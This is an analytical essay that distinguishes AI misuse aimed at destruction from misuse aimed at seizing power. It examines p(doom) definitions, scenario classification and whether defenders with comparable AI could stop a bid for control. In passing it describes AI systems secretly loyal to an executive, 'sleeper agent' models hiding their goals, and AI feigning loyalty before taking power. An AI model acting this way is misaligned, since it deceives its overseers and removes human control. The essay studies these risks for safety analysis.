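# AI misuse that ends in destruction rather than control

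## Two ways that misuse of AI could end in irreversible harm

Misuse of AI occurs when people cause harm with an AI system that does what they ask. The world can repair the damage from most misuse, such as fraud or a break-in at one company's network. Writers on AI risk worry about a much smaller set of cases in which the damage might be permanent. People could use advanced AI either to take lasting control over everyone else or to destroy so much that humanity never recovers, which would leave nobody in control.

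In a seizure of power, a faction inside a government might control the country's most capable AI systems and use them to watch its opponents, run the security services without officers who might refuse an order, and hold back anyone who tries to build comparable systems. Elections might continue, but no vote, strike, mutiny or foreign army could remove the faction, and its heirs would inherit the same systems. Nearly everyone would survive but lose any say over the future.

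A few dozen people who want the world to end could use AI to supply the expertise they lack and help them start a pandemic. They would be unable to control its spread, would have no cure to sell, and would make no demands. They might well die of it themselves. *ASI existential risk* (Nielsen, 2025) works through a case of this kind, in which a doomsday cultist seeks help from an artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task.

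The cultist has a real precedent in Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released poison gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives the cult's motive as bringing about the end of the world. According to Nielsen, its leaders tried and failed to gain political power in 1990, and only afterwards moved from predicting the apocalypse to trying to cause it. They expected to be among a saved elect, but that does not amount to a plan to govern the survivors.

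### Misuse, misalignment and permanence

In both scenarios the AI serves the people who direct it, whereas in a misaligned takeover AI systems gain control of the world in pursuit of goals that people did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the approach of the AI company Google DeepMind, identifies the adversary as the user in cases of misuse and the AI itself in cases of misalignment. Its definition of misuse also requires the user to act against the developer's intent. That makes sense for a company deciding how to guard its own product, but it leaves out a developer who gives the harmful orders, or a government that has taken over the developer. The faction in the example above might own its systems, so misuse has to mean harm by anyone who directs the system, whether or not they own it.

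In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) call an AI system aligned, in a narrow technical sense, if it tries to do what its designers or users want, even if what they want is harmful. They therefore ask whom a system is aligned with. If its goals matched those of every being whose interests count morally, it would have no one to harm on someone else's behalf. An AI aligned with only one company, army or customer could still help it harm others.

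Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also point out that misuse depends on alignment. Nobody can found a dictatorship on an AI that does not reliably carry out its operators' plans. Alignment comes in degrees, though, and they allow that a partly aligned system, if powerful enough, might still permit a single catastrophic act of misuse. Such a system might therefore be enough for the cult, which may need its help only once, whereas the faction needs systems that reliably follow its orders for decades.

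Power concentration occurs when a person, group or state gains power over others that the usual checks no longer restrain. It varies in degree and can happen without anyone planning it. Its deliberate extreme is misuse for seizing power, in which someone uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. Misuse for destruction ends in mass death or collapse, and nobody gains lasting control.

| Outcome | What the AI is doing | Who holds lasting control afterwards |
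|---|---|---|
| Misaligned takeover | Pursuing goals that people did not intend | AI systems |
| Misuse for seizing power | What its users ask | A person, group or state |
| Misuse for destruction | What its users ask | Nobody |

An existential catastrophe is extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a catastrophe from which humanity would be unable to recover, and they count a permanent dystopian society as well as extinction. Either kind of misuse could therefore qualify, but under different conditions. The faction's rule would have to last, and be bad enough to deprive people of most of what they could otherwise have had. The pandemic would have to kill everyone or leave survivors who never rebuild. An event that kills a large share of the population is usually called a global catastrophe, though authors set different thresholds.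 A plague that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but it might not be an existential one.

Not everyone separates these two outcomes. Nielsen openly uses "xrisk", short for existential risk, to also cover events that would kill hundreds of millions or billions of people without directly causing extinction. Nielsen reasonably argues that the analysis overlaps and that such a catastrophe could set off wars and breakdowns that then cause extinction. But anyone who takes a probability from such a discussion needs to know which of the two outcomes it refers to.

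### Why the debate turned on control

The standard measure of victory in this literature is a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve "complete world domination". Later writers have tried to make this more exact. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) equates it with having effective countermeasures against all possible moves by one's opponents. In *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, Pimpale requires both the ability to stop every other actor from developing stronger technology while continuing one's own development, and a plausible political will to use that ability.

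The idea grew out of a particular picture of how AI would arrive, which Pimpale traces to the statistician I. J. Good. In 1965 Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine would be better than people at designing still more intelligent machines, so each generation would build a better one until humans were far behind. By 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety, was warning that this could end in human extinction, and he thought the process might take days or even hours. If one project can get that far ahead that quickly, its nearest rival hardly matters. Bostrom had meanwhile written about the "singleton", a permanent world government with a single decision-making agency.

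Sebastian Benthall's critique, *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), lays out the resulting argument as a chain of propositions. People, governments and computers are all intelligent systems in contest with one another. A system that undergoes an intelligence explosion, a rapidly accelerating rise in its own intelligence, is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage over the rest. Whatever holds that advantage determines the fate of the world. If all this is true, there is little left to ask except who wins and what the winner wants, so the model doesn't account for harm that leaves no winner.

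A second argument explains why an AI would try to win in the first place. Under the instrumental convergence thesis, which Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro made influential, some intermediate goals, including power, are useful for almost any final goal, so an AI with nearly any unintended goal could achieve it more easily with humanity out of the way. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung defend a cautious version of the thesis, which they consider credible but not yet established. They take seriously the objection that moderate power might serve most goals about as well as extreme power.

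Concern about misuse then followed the same pattern. If a misaligned AI would be strong enough to dominate humanity, so would the people whom an aligned AI obeys. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, following the philosopher Simon Friederich, introduce misuse this way, with humans who use AI to take control covertly or to manipulate populations into accepting them as leaders. They later mention biological weapons as something ill-motivated users might attempt, but they define catastrophe at the outset as subjugation.

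Strategists of great-power rivalry have since adopted the vocabulary. Pimpale credits much of this shift to Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), which forecast a race between the United States and China for exclusive control of advanced AI. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, analyses whether China would sabotage American AI projects for fear of near-total disempowerment, and describes a decisive strategic advantage as "a position of unrivaled dominance on the world stage". These writers treat a state rather than a machine as the possible winner, but they still ask who will win.

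There is a decent case for this emphasis, since lasting control is irreversible by definition, whereas calling a plague irreversible requires showing that the survivors could not recover. However, *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, notes that domination may be a much higher bar than destruction or the threat of destruction, because a ruler has to be safe from attack, perhaps including future attack. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, had already proposed a lower threshold, a "major strategic advantage", which is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. Sotala's example is an AI that acts too early, fails to take over, and kills hundreds of millions of people in the attempt. Sotala was writing about machines, but the cult with its pandemic also meets this threshold without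 meeting Bostrom's.

Pimpale gives an example on the border between control and destruction: a bioweapon that kills 99% of humanity and spares a chosen few who are immune. A terrorist group might accept those deaths to gain supremacy, but a democracy would not. Without the immunity, the same weapon would kill at least as many people and give no one an advantage.

Nielsen goes further and calls the fixation on rogue AI a mistake, for two reasons. People who find it implausible that machines will escape control dismiss existential risk altogether. People who find it plausible go into alignment research, which speeds up the arrival of very capable systems and does nothing about what their owners might do with them. Nielsen thinks the fundamental issue is the power that the machines confer, whoever wields it. The first complaint seems right, and it matters most for interpreting estimates, because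 a low probability of losing control to AI is very little evidence about the probability of a catastrophe that needs no loss of control. But who wields the power still matters, because their goals determine what would count as success and therefore what it would take to stop them.

### The defender argument

The most common reason for worrying less about misuse is that people who try to misuse advanced AI will face others with equally capable aligned AI and more resources, and will therefore fail. This may be called the defender argument.

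Misaligned takeover looks worse than misuse because defenders might have no AI they can rely on. If developers train their systems in similar ways, a flaw that turns one system against its makers may be present in the others, including those meant to protect people. In cases of misuse, alignment has worked at least well enough for each system to serve its owner, and most owners do not want to be ruled by a faction or killed by a virus. Someone who trusts the defender argument can therefore treat misuse as a small remaining risk and focus almost entirely on alignment.

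In a contest over control, a state can defend itself by keeping level with its rivals, because a would-be ruler needs to be ahead. Delaney observes that the gap in capabilities is what counts between rival states, so China is unlikely to be disempowered if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's.

Keeping level is much less obviously a defence against a pandemic. The cult does not have to be ahead of the rest of the world to cause one, and the rest of the world has to turn its superior resources into detection, arrests or medicine before too many people die. Nielsen considers the argument that societies will screen, police and regulate, and that "we'll have ASI to help us too!", and calls it "the best skeptical response of all". Nielsen expects these defences to work in the short term but doubts that they will over the medium term, partly because nothing guarantees that defence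 is as easy as attack. The argument therefore needs to be tested separately against a faction that wants to rule and a group that wants to destroy.

### What p(doom) leaves open

Estimates of AI risk are usually given as a single number, p(doom), which is a person's probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. The term began partly as a joke, but researchers, executives and journalists now use it widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that there is no standard way to calculate it, and that each figure reflects one person's judgment about matters such as how hard alignment is and how well governments will cope. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who has given his own estimate, told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities is making a wild guess, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026).

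It is often unclear which outcome a p(doom) guess refers to, which makes the guess less useful. Axios explains that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives a similar range, including "permanent disempowerment of humanity", but does not specify whether machines or other people would do the disempowering.

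The definition of p(doom) can vary even within a single work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) introduces it in the main text as the risk of human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but a footnote quoting Wikipedia defines it as the probability of "existentially catastrophic outcomes" as a result of AI. The cult's pandemic could count only under the footnote's definition, because nobody in that story loses control of an AI.

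Estimates of "doom" can depend heavily on how the word is defined. Suppose two hypothetical forecasters both assign 6% to misaligned takeover, 3% to misuse for seizing power and 2% to misuse for destruction, with no overlap and every case permanent. One defines "doom" as losing control to AI and reports 6%. The other defines it as any existential catastrophe that AI brings about and reports 11%. They seem to disagree about the technology, but the gap comes entirely from their definitions.

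Forecasters can also leave destruction out of their estimates for less visible reasons. One who counts only strict extinction will exclude a pandemic with scattered survivors, even if those survivors never rebuild. Another may classify an AI-assisted plague as bioterrorism because people released it and AI only helped. Both choices are defensible, but a reader who sees only the headline figure cannot tell whether the forecaster thought destruction unlikely, counted it elsewhere or never considered it. Comparing two published probabilities therefore requires finding out whether and where each one includes destruction.

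## Deciding which outcome a scenario belongs to

Writers categorize AI misuse differently, which makes it harder to find the risk of destruction in their estimates. Some classify scenarios by what the attacker wants, and others by how strong the attacker was to begin with or by the kind of disaster that follows. The same plague can therefore fall into a different category in each scheme.

### Aims, starting power and types of event

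The phrases "misuse for destruction" and "misuse for seizing power" come from *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei imagines 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, suddenly appearing in one datacentre, and considers what a national security adviser should fear from them. If these geniuses follow instructions, terrorists might hire a few and become far more destructive. Or a dictator or a rogue company might own them all and use them to dominate the world.

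Destruction and seizing power are different aims, but Amodei also associates destruction with individuals and small groups, and seizing power with larger, more established actors. Anyone who wants to seize power has to overcome everyone else, so the main concern is the strongest actors and those closest to AI. Destruction takes little strength if it is much harder to prevent than to cause, and then the main concern is the number of possible attackers, most of them small. Amodei thinks we should probably worry substantially more about the seizure of power.

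This is good reasoning about where each danger is most likely to come from. It works less well for sorting scenarios, because it has no obvious place for a state that uses AI to destroy. In a footnote, Amodei defers states to the chapter on seizing power. The uses of AI that worry Amodei most in that chapter are autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic planning, a list that doesn't include a plague started by a government.

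Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argues that the word "misuse" covers two quite different threats. In the first, people who are currently weak gain offense-dominant capabilities, which help attackers more than defenders. His standard example is terrorists who use AI to design a biological weapon they could not have made alone. Aum Shinrikyo tried hard to make such weapons and failed. In the second threat, people who are already powerful gain far more power over everyone else. A head of government might stage a coup and install a permanent regime, or the head of an AI company might become dictator of the world.

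The dividing line here is how much power the actors start with. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) draws a similar line by dividing threats to national security among rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. Starting power often predicts the outcome, but a weak group can try to rule, as Aum Shinrikyo's leaders did when they ran for parliament in 1990, and a strong one can wreck the world and gain nothing.

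A report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, goes by type of event instead. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, began with a 2019 survey in which researchers spread their probabilities over five AI disaster scenarios and an "other" box. Going by medians, around 40% of the probability fell on war, misuse and "other", although the respondents' median confidence in their own answers was only 2 out of 7. Martin rearranged this material into three main categories and rated each by judgment:

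| Category | What happens | Severity | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | AI causes or worsens a war that ends in catastrophe | High | Moderate |
| Totalitarianism | A bad value system gains absolute control over most or all of humanity | Moderate to high | Low |
| Decay | Society becomes fragile, or dangerous weapons spread | Moderate to low | High |

Martin ranks war as the biggest threat overall, because wars have an obvious route to mass death and plenty of precedent.

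Martin calls this classification outcomes-based, which is nearly true of its top level, where either humans go extinct or a stable social order permanently curtails their potential. Below that, Martin splits the extinctions by cause. Extinction by weapons belongs to War if it happens in a war and otherwise to Decay, which also covers misinformation, unemployment and addiction to virtual companions. Martin's view of destruction is therefore split between two categories, and Martin concedes that the main terrorism scenario has much in common with the war scenarios and may be comparably dangerous. The scheme also has no category for scattered survivors who never rebuild, even though one of the war stories ends with survivors in a post-apocalyptic landscape.

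*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) covers only scenarios in which all or almost all humans die, and sorts them by who intended to kill: nobody, a state, an institution, individuals or an AI. It is a useful collection of destruction scenarios, but it leaves out any dictatorship that keeps its subjects alive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) has a longer list of attributes. Its entry for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers intent, competence, whether humans or AI systems are responsible, and whether one agent or several are involved, but not who is in charge afterwards.

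80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, comes closest to dividing scenarios by outcome. Its profile *Catastrophic AI misuse* covers the countries, groups and individuals who might use AI to create weapons of mass destruction, and *Extreme power concentration* is a separate profile. But the first profile is defined by the type of weapon rather than by outcome. It includes terrorists who want a weapon for leverage, and they might end up in control if their threats worked well enough.

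### States and the worst bioweapons

In *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk drawing on research done at OpenAI, Richard Ngo (2024) points out that people usually discuss bioweapons as something terrorists might build with openly available AI, although most of the worst ones probably come from state militaries. A scenario can therefore end in destruction without involving terrorists, and confusing the two can lead to the opposite policy. Restricting access to AI models looks sensible if the danger is a terrorist group. But a military programme will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes it, so open models might mostly help people defend against it.

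Suppose a state's laboratory uses AI to design a pathogen, and the pathogen kills most of humanity. Sorted by outcome, this case is destruction. Under Amodei's footnote it would count as seizing power, even though nobody seized power. It fits neither of Shlegeris's categories, because the state was never weak and gained no power over anyone. Martin would call it War if an army used the pathogen and Decay if it got out some other way.

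Ngo's point is about who builds the worst weapons, but other actors may be more likely to cause a catastrophe with them. Martin notes that states generally have little interest in bioweapons because they have limited tactical use. 80,000 Hours expects large companies and major governments to control the AI systems that could create new weapons of mass destruction. It thinks terrorists and rogue states are less likely to have these systems, though they might steal a model, get around its safeguards or use one that anybody can download. If both are right, the most capable actors have little reason to start a plague. A state weapons programme would then be more likely to end in catastrophe through war, accident or theft than through a decision to kill everyone.

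Ngo goes further and proposes dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. As AI systems become agents, misusing one will increasingly mean telling it to act on its own, which from outside looks much like a system acting unprompted. Ngo's replacement is the "misaligned coalition", a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately, whoever is in charge of it. This may be a sensible way to organise monitoring, since companies have to watch both users and AI systems with much the same equipment, but it works poorly for counting destructive scenarios. Ngo lists terrorist groups among the coalitions, but the definition requires an attempt to grab power, so it leaves out doomsday cults, which make no such attempt.

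### Three questions for sorting a scenario

Most scenarios become easier to place after three questions:

1. Does anyone hold lasting control afterwards?
2. Did the plan need the attacker to survive and govern?
3. Can the survivors undo the result?

A scenario counts as seizing power if a person, group or state ends up in lasting control over everyone else, however many people die in the process. It counts as destruction if nobody ends up with such control and the result is mass death or collapse.

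A successful coup does not automatically give the plotters "lasting control over everyone else". 80,000 Hours points out that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so a group that captured one institution may still be far from deciding the future. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how plotters might extend their control. If they took over the country that leads in AI, its advantage might eventually let them control the rest of the world, and AI systems could go on pursuing the plotters' goals indefinitely.

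The classification also depends on when the outcome is judged. Forethought considers plotters who use AI systems that are only pretending to be loyal. Their coup might succeed until the systems take power for themselves. That scenario starts as a human seizure of power but belongs with misaligned takeover.

Amodei imagines a scenario that is harder to classify, in which the world has split into several autocratic blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. No bloc can defeat the others, but each can hold down its own population permanently. Although nobody has a decisive strategic advantage or rules the world, nearly everyone lives under a ruler they cannot remove. It therefore makes more sense to count this scenario as seizing power than to leave it out, as long as the forecaster mentions that there are several rulers.

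The second question is what the attackers needed, which can differ from what drove them. Critch and Tsimerman list a craving for power among the possible motives for killing everyone, in people who feel that doing so would be the ultimate expression of their dominance. Such people want power in a sense, but their plan leaves no one to govern and may not require them to survive.

Whether the attackers mean to govern doesn't change which outcome a scenario belongs to, but it affects which version of the defender argument applies. Attackers who mean to govern have a reason to fear retaliation, while a doomsday cult may have none.

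The third question decides whether the catastrophe is existential. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that showing AI could cause severe disruption is a weaker claim than showing that the damage would be permanent. Recovery is hard to judge, and "unknown" is a good answer at this stage, better than inferring permanence from the death toll.

### Some hard cases

In the table below, the outcome often differs from the one planned. Extortion and conquest each appear twice because either plan can end in destruction or in control.

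| Scenario | Lasting control afterwards? | Did the plan need the attacker to survive and govern? | Can survivors undo it? | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A failed coup escalates into nuclear war | No | Yes | Unknown | Destruction |
| A state weapons programme leaks a pathogen | No | There was no plan to attack | Unknown | Destruction |
| Extortionists threaten a plague and the world submits for good | Yes | Yes | No, while the threat holds | Seizing power |
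| Extortionists fail to get their way and the plague spreads | No | To survive, at least | Unknown | Destruction |
| Mass killing opens the way to a successful conquest | Yes | Yes | No, while the conqueror's rule lasts | Seizing power |
| Mass killing begins a conquest that then collapses | No | Yes | Unknown | Destruction |

In April 1961, four French generals rebelled in Algeria while France was preparing its fourth nuclear test there (discussed in Arms Control Wonk's *A Nuclear Coup*, 2012). According to Jadaliyya's *An Atomic "Adventure" in Empire Algeria, April 1961*, the test came up in discussions about what might happen if the generals got hold of the device. The analyst Bruno Tertrais argues that the crisis pushed officials at the site to carry out the test on 25 April, sooner than they otherwise would have and in poor weather. Nobody used a nuclear weapon against anyone, so the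 episode is evidence that a coup can put control of such weapons in doubt, but not that it will lead to their use.

With advanced AI, escalation might begin before a bid for power had succeeded. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect rivals to answer any attempt at a strategic monopoly with sabotage, from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on datacentres. They think the threat of sabotage could deter such attempts and keep the peace. If it didn't, the defenders might stop the would-be ruler but still end up in a ruinous war. A forecaster who gives such a bid a 10% chance of success can't assume that the other 90% is harmless, because some of those failures belong under destruction.

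The accidental leak still counts as misuse because the scientists asked the AI to help make a weapon, and it did. If thieves stole the pathogen and released it on purpose, the relevant plan would be theirs rather than the state's, but the scenario would still belong to this outcome as long as nobody ended up in control.

Critch and Tsimerman give a detailed example of extortion. Robotics companies are fighting their own governments, and one company secretly develops a pathogen along with a vaccine. In desperation, it sends out drones to release the pathogen, hoping to protect its staff with the vaccine and use it to bargain for their safety. The bargaining fails, and most humans die within months. The company needed to survive but had no particular plan to govern, which is why the table says "to survive, at least". Other extortionists might get what they want, because a threat of destruction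 can give leverage even to people who would lose by carrying it out. If they collected a ransom and disappeared, the scenario would be neither kind of catastrophe.

A death toll is most misleading about the outcome when the killing is a means of conquest. The weapon from the previous section that kills 99% of humanity and spares an immune few would leave those few in charge if everything went to plan. This would still count as control over everyone else, even with hardly anyone else left, because the conquerors would decide what happened next and their plan would depend on their surviving to do so.

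A scenario can also begin with the threat of destruction and end in control. In one of Martin's totalitarian stories, an alliance of western countries sets out to protect the world from rogue AI and AI misuse. Fear of mass terror attacks leads its members to adopt ever heavier surveillance, which never ends. The story belongs with the control outcomes because its lasting result is a surveillance state. If no one in the alliance set out to take power, it is a case of power concentration without a deliberate seizure.

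### What a wrong sorting costs

AI companies mainly try to prevent misuse by making their models refuse dangerous requests and by blocking dangerous answers. They can also leave hazardous knowledge out of the training data. Amodei describes how Anthropic added a classifier, a separate program that detects and blocks bioweapons-related material, which accounts for close to 5% of the total cost of running some of its models. All of these measures limit what an outside user can get from the model, so they could stop, or at least slow, a terrorist with a subscription.

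Shlegeris argues that safeguards do nothing against an authorised user at the top. The head of an AI company can order a version of the model without them, and so can a government that takes over the company. Security against theft wouldn't help either, because these people don't need to steal the model. Shlegeris complains that people often talk as though work against terrorist misuse covers misuse in general, when it leaves out what Shlegeris considers the more worrying part.

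Treating all misuse as one risk can make a large difference to an estimate. Suppose a forecaster assigns 3% to misuse for seizing power and 2% to misuse for destruction. Suppose also that insiders make all the attempts to seize power, outside users make all the destructive attacks, and refusals and filters stop nine out of ten destructive attacks. The total falls from 5% to 3.2%. A forecaster who applied the same reduction to all misuse would report 0.5%.

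"Nothing" may be slightly too strong. In reply to Shlegeris, one commenter argued that if the ordinary model refuses to help with a takeover, a chief executive has to obtain a version that doesn't, and the company can restrict that version and require approval to use it. This seems right for an executive whose colleagues can still say no, but it is much less reassuring when the threat is a government that writes the rules. Forethought also wants models to refuse to help with coups, but it adds protections against insiders, such as audits for hidden loyalties, security that holds even against senior executives, and a rule that no one person should direct enough military AI to stage a coup. It accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of these protections.

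Some remedies even conflict. To prevent a coup, Forethought recommends sharing the most advanced capabilities among several independent parties so that no small group has them to itself. To prevent terrorism, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to keep capabilities that could be used as weapons away from rogue actors. A government could do both by sharing only with vetted institutions, but each additional institution is another place from which terrorists might steal a model.

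The safeguards that could make a scenario less likely depend on the attacker's starting position as well as the outcome. A general who orders an AI system to design a plague may cause destruction, but filters meant for the public won't stop the order because the general is an authorised user. It is therefore worth recording the starting position alongside the outcome, which determines the category in which the scenario's probability is counted.

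## Testing the defender argument against a bid for control

A would-be ruler has to beat everyone else and keep them beaten, so a bid for control ought to be the easiest kind of misuse for defenders to stop. The defender argument rests on four premises:

1. Defenders have aligned AI about as capable as the attacker's.
2. Defenders hold most of the world's resources, such as computing power, money, factories and weapons.
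3. Control is contested. The attacker can gain it only at other people's expense, and those people resist.
4. Influence follows resources, so a group with a given share of the resources can win about the same share of influence over the future.

If all four hold, an attacker who starts with a small share of the resources should end up with a small share of the influence, far short of control over everyone else.

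### Stealing the attacker's strategy

The fourth premise is the least obvious. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave it its usual form in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019): whatever strategy one group uses to gain long-run influence, a group of similar size with different values can match it. If an attacker builds datacentres and recruits allies, others can do the same. Both sides are collecting flexible influence, meaning resources and power that they can decide how to use later, so even a tyrant and a democracy want much the same things until they use it.

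In Christiano's example, unaligned AI controls 1% of the world's resources and humans control 99%. The humans split into 99 groups, each as effective as the AI at gaining influence. The AI and the 99 groups should therefore all end up with equal shares, so humans can hope to decide how at least 99% of the universe's resources get used. The arithmetic is the same if a human faction replaces the AI.

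Christiano took the symmetry argument from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, players compete for shares of a fixed prize, and in a symmetric game the rules treat every player alike. Taylor proved that a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players, where k is a whole number above 1, can secure at least that fraction of the prize on average if it knows the other side's strategy. The coalition divides into k − 1 teams, each as large as the opposition, and each team independently copies the opposition's strategy. All the teams and the opposition then have the same expected share, so the opposition can expect no more than 1/k. Christiano's example is the case where k is 100. The large coalition doesn't need to be especially well organised, because each team only has to coordinate as well as the opposition does.

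The theorem guarantees less to smaller majorities. A coalition with 60% of the players has more than half of them but less than two-thirds, so it is guaranteed only half the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that this guarantee can't be raised, since in some games a coalition of nearly two-thirds can't get more than half.

Taylor also proved that a minority can't count on getting much. In one game that illustrates this, each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and everyone who picked the most popular number shares the prize. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number will take almost everything, because each outsider has only one chance in 1,000 of guessing it. This result helps defenders when they are in the majority, but it equally helps a majority that follows a tyrant.

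The theorems are also about averages. If the contest for control is winner-take-all, an expected share of 1% means a 1% chance of ruling the world. Suppose 20 of 100 equal groups want to rule. Symmetry alone would then give a 20% chance that one of them succeeds. A lower figure requires assuming that the other 80 will unite against anyone who tries. They have good reason to, but this assumption is a judgment about politics and doesn't follow from the theorem.

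Copying is also harder in practice. Taylor notes that the best way to gain resources depends on facts such as one's location, so defenders would have to copy a rival's general method and adapt it to their own position. For example, a general's plan for seizing the capital is of little use to a civil servant. According to Forethought, coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. A small share of a country's army can therefore win all of the power in that country, which is a clear exception to the fourth premise. It is less of an exception for the world as a whole, because coup plotters take over a state that already exists, and there is no world government to take over in the same way.

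### Why the argument works better against people than against machines

Christiano was writing about unaligned AI, where the defenders' own systems may share the attacker's flaw. If half of the AI managing the humans' 99% had that flaw, humans would really control about 50%, and they might not know which 50%.

If a faction's AI reliably obeys it, that is evidence that other developers can make their AI obey too. So someone can think a misaligned takeover is quite likely and still expect most human bids for power to fail.

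Secret loyalties are the main exception. Forethought describes a chief executive who replaces the company's staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the chief executive. That generation builds the same loyalty into its successors, some of which eventually run military equipment. Researchers have already built "sleeper agents", experimental models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. In Forethought's story, alignment has worked, but the defenders' AI serves the attacker. The first premise therefore requires AI that is aligned with the defenders in particular.

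### Keeping up with the leader

Amodei considers the objection that people could counter the tools of autocracy with their own drones, better cyberdefence and some way of immunising people against propaganda. He replies that these defences all require AI comparable to the attacker's, so the question reduces to whether there is a balance of power in AI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun made a bolder case for optimism in a debate reported by The Next Web (2019). He argued that, given similar computing resources, a second machine built solely to neutralise an evil superintelligence would win every time, because specialised machines beat general ones. But an actor with a runaway lead in AI would deny the defending machine those resources.

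Amodei worries that self-improving AI of the kind I. J. Good imagined could upset this balance by giving the leader a "runaway advantage" that nobody else could overcome. In January 2026 he wrote that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work on new models, and that AI might be only one or two years from building its successors autonomously.

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told 80,000 Hours that even a slight lead starts to widen if AIs grow faster than exponentially. If they all grow exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. The worst case is a sudden breakthrough that its discoverer can exploit before anyone else finds it.

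Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) applies the same idea to national economies. It uses the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), in which Y₀ is an economy's starting size, t is time and k is a constant. Under this equation, larger economies grow faster, and each economy's output becomes infinite at a finite date. Suppose two economies start at 60 and 40, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. The ratio is 2 to 1 halfway to the larger economy's date, 6 to 1 after 90% of the time has passed, and 51 to 1 after 99%. No real economy's output becomes infinite, but a modest lead can become a huge one if growth follows this path for just a while.

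Under the equation, defenders also do better as a bloc. Countries that trade extensively grow more like a single economy, so a leader with 25% of world output, roughly the American share today, would fall behind a bloc made up of everyone else. To outgrow the rest of the world, a country or bloc needs to start with more than half of world output. Forethought thinks the United States could plausibly pass that mark by leading in AI, and notes that the United States and its allies together are already above it.

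Followers can also copy the leader's technology, which Forethought considers the most convincing objection to its own argument. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. To stop such copying, a government would have to prevent its own companies from making profitable sales abroad, and would still have to deal with spies and hackers. One commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* replies that leaks and spying happen at a human pace, so if China were making progress at 100 times the normal speed, its ideas would not reach the United States 100 times faster. This seems right about spies, but it is less clear for products on open sale, which a follower's own AI could help take apart, though the leader might have better technology by then.

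In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), Tobias Sytsma, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, tried to model when a lead fades and when it grows. He ran thousands of simulations of two competing economies. The leader got a head start of 3 to 24 months, and other values, such as how quickly technology spreads, came from deliberately wide ranges. About 20% of the runs tended back towards parity, however long the head start. In 39% to 62%, depending on the head start and how quickly capital could adjust, the leader had 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. In the rest, the gap was growing, but the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years.

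Self-improving AI was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. It also made late resistance much less effective. Sytsma tested a policy in which the follower imposed tight controls on advanced computing and infrastructure only once the leader was five times richer. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in about 12% of cases with self-improving AI and about 93% of cases without it.

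These percentages show how often each result appeared across the chosen ranges of values, not how likely one country is to dominate, since nobody knows which values are realistic. Sytsma also leaves out misuse, alliances and military force, and stresses that economic dominance doesn't by itself let the leader coerce anyone. Still, the simulations give a reason to doubt that defenders can wait for clear proof of a runaway lead before they respond.

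Vitalik Buterin responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems built by a leading company take over the world, by arguing that other people would have ways to protect themselves. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027* challenged him to write out the story in detail, and predicted trouble over who would build the defensive tools and when. By the time anyone could build them, the leading company and its AI might already be working to undermine the builders. The same timing problem would arise if the leading AI obeyed a human ruler.

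### Bids that nobody resists

Even defenders as capable as the attacker have to notice a bid for control and be willing to oppose it. Amodei isn't confident that nuclear weapons guarantee a country can resist conquest whatever happens in AI. He suggests that powerful AI might find ways to locate and strike nuclear submarines, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. He also says a takeover might rely only on surveillance and propaganda, so that there is never a clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense.

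Economic dominance might be just as hard to respond to. Forethought points out that a country that outgrew the rest of the world could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking an international norm. Its rivals would have to decide when its faster growth had become a threat, and businesses that profited from trade with the leader would have a strong reason to argue for waiting.

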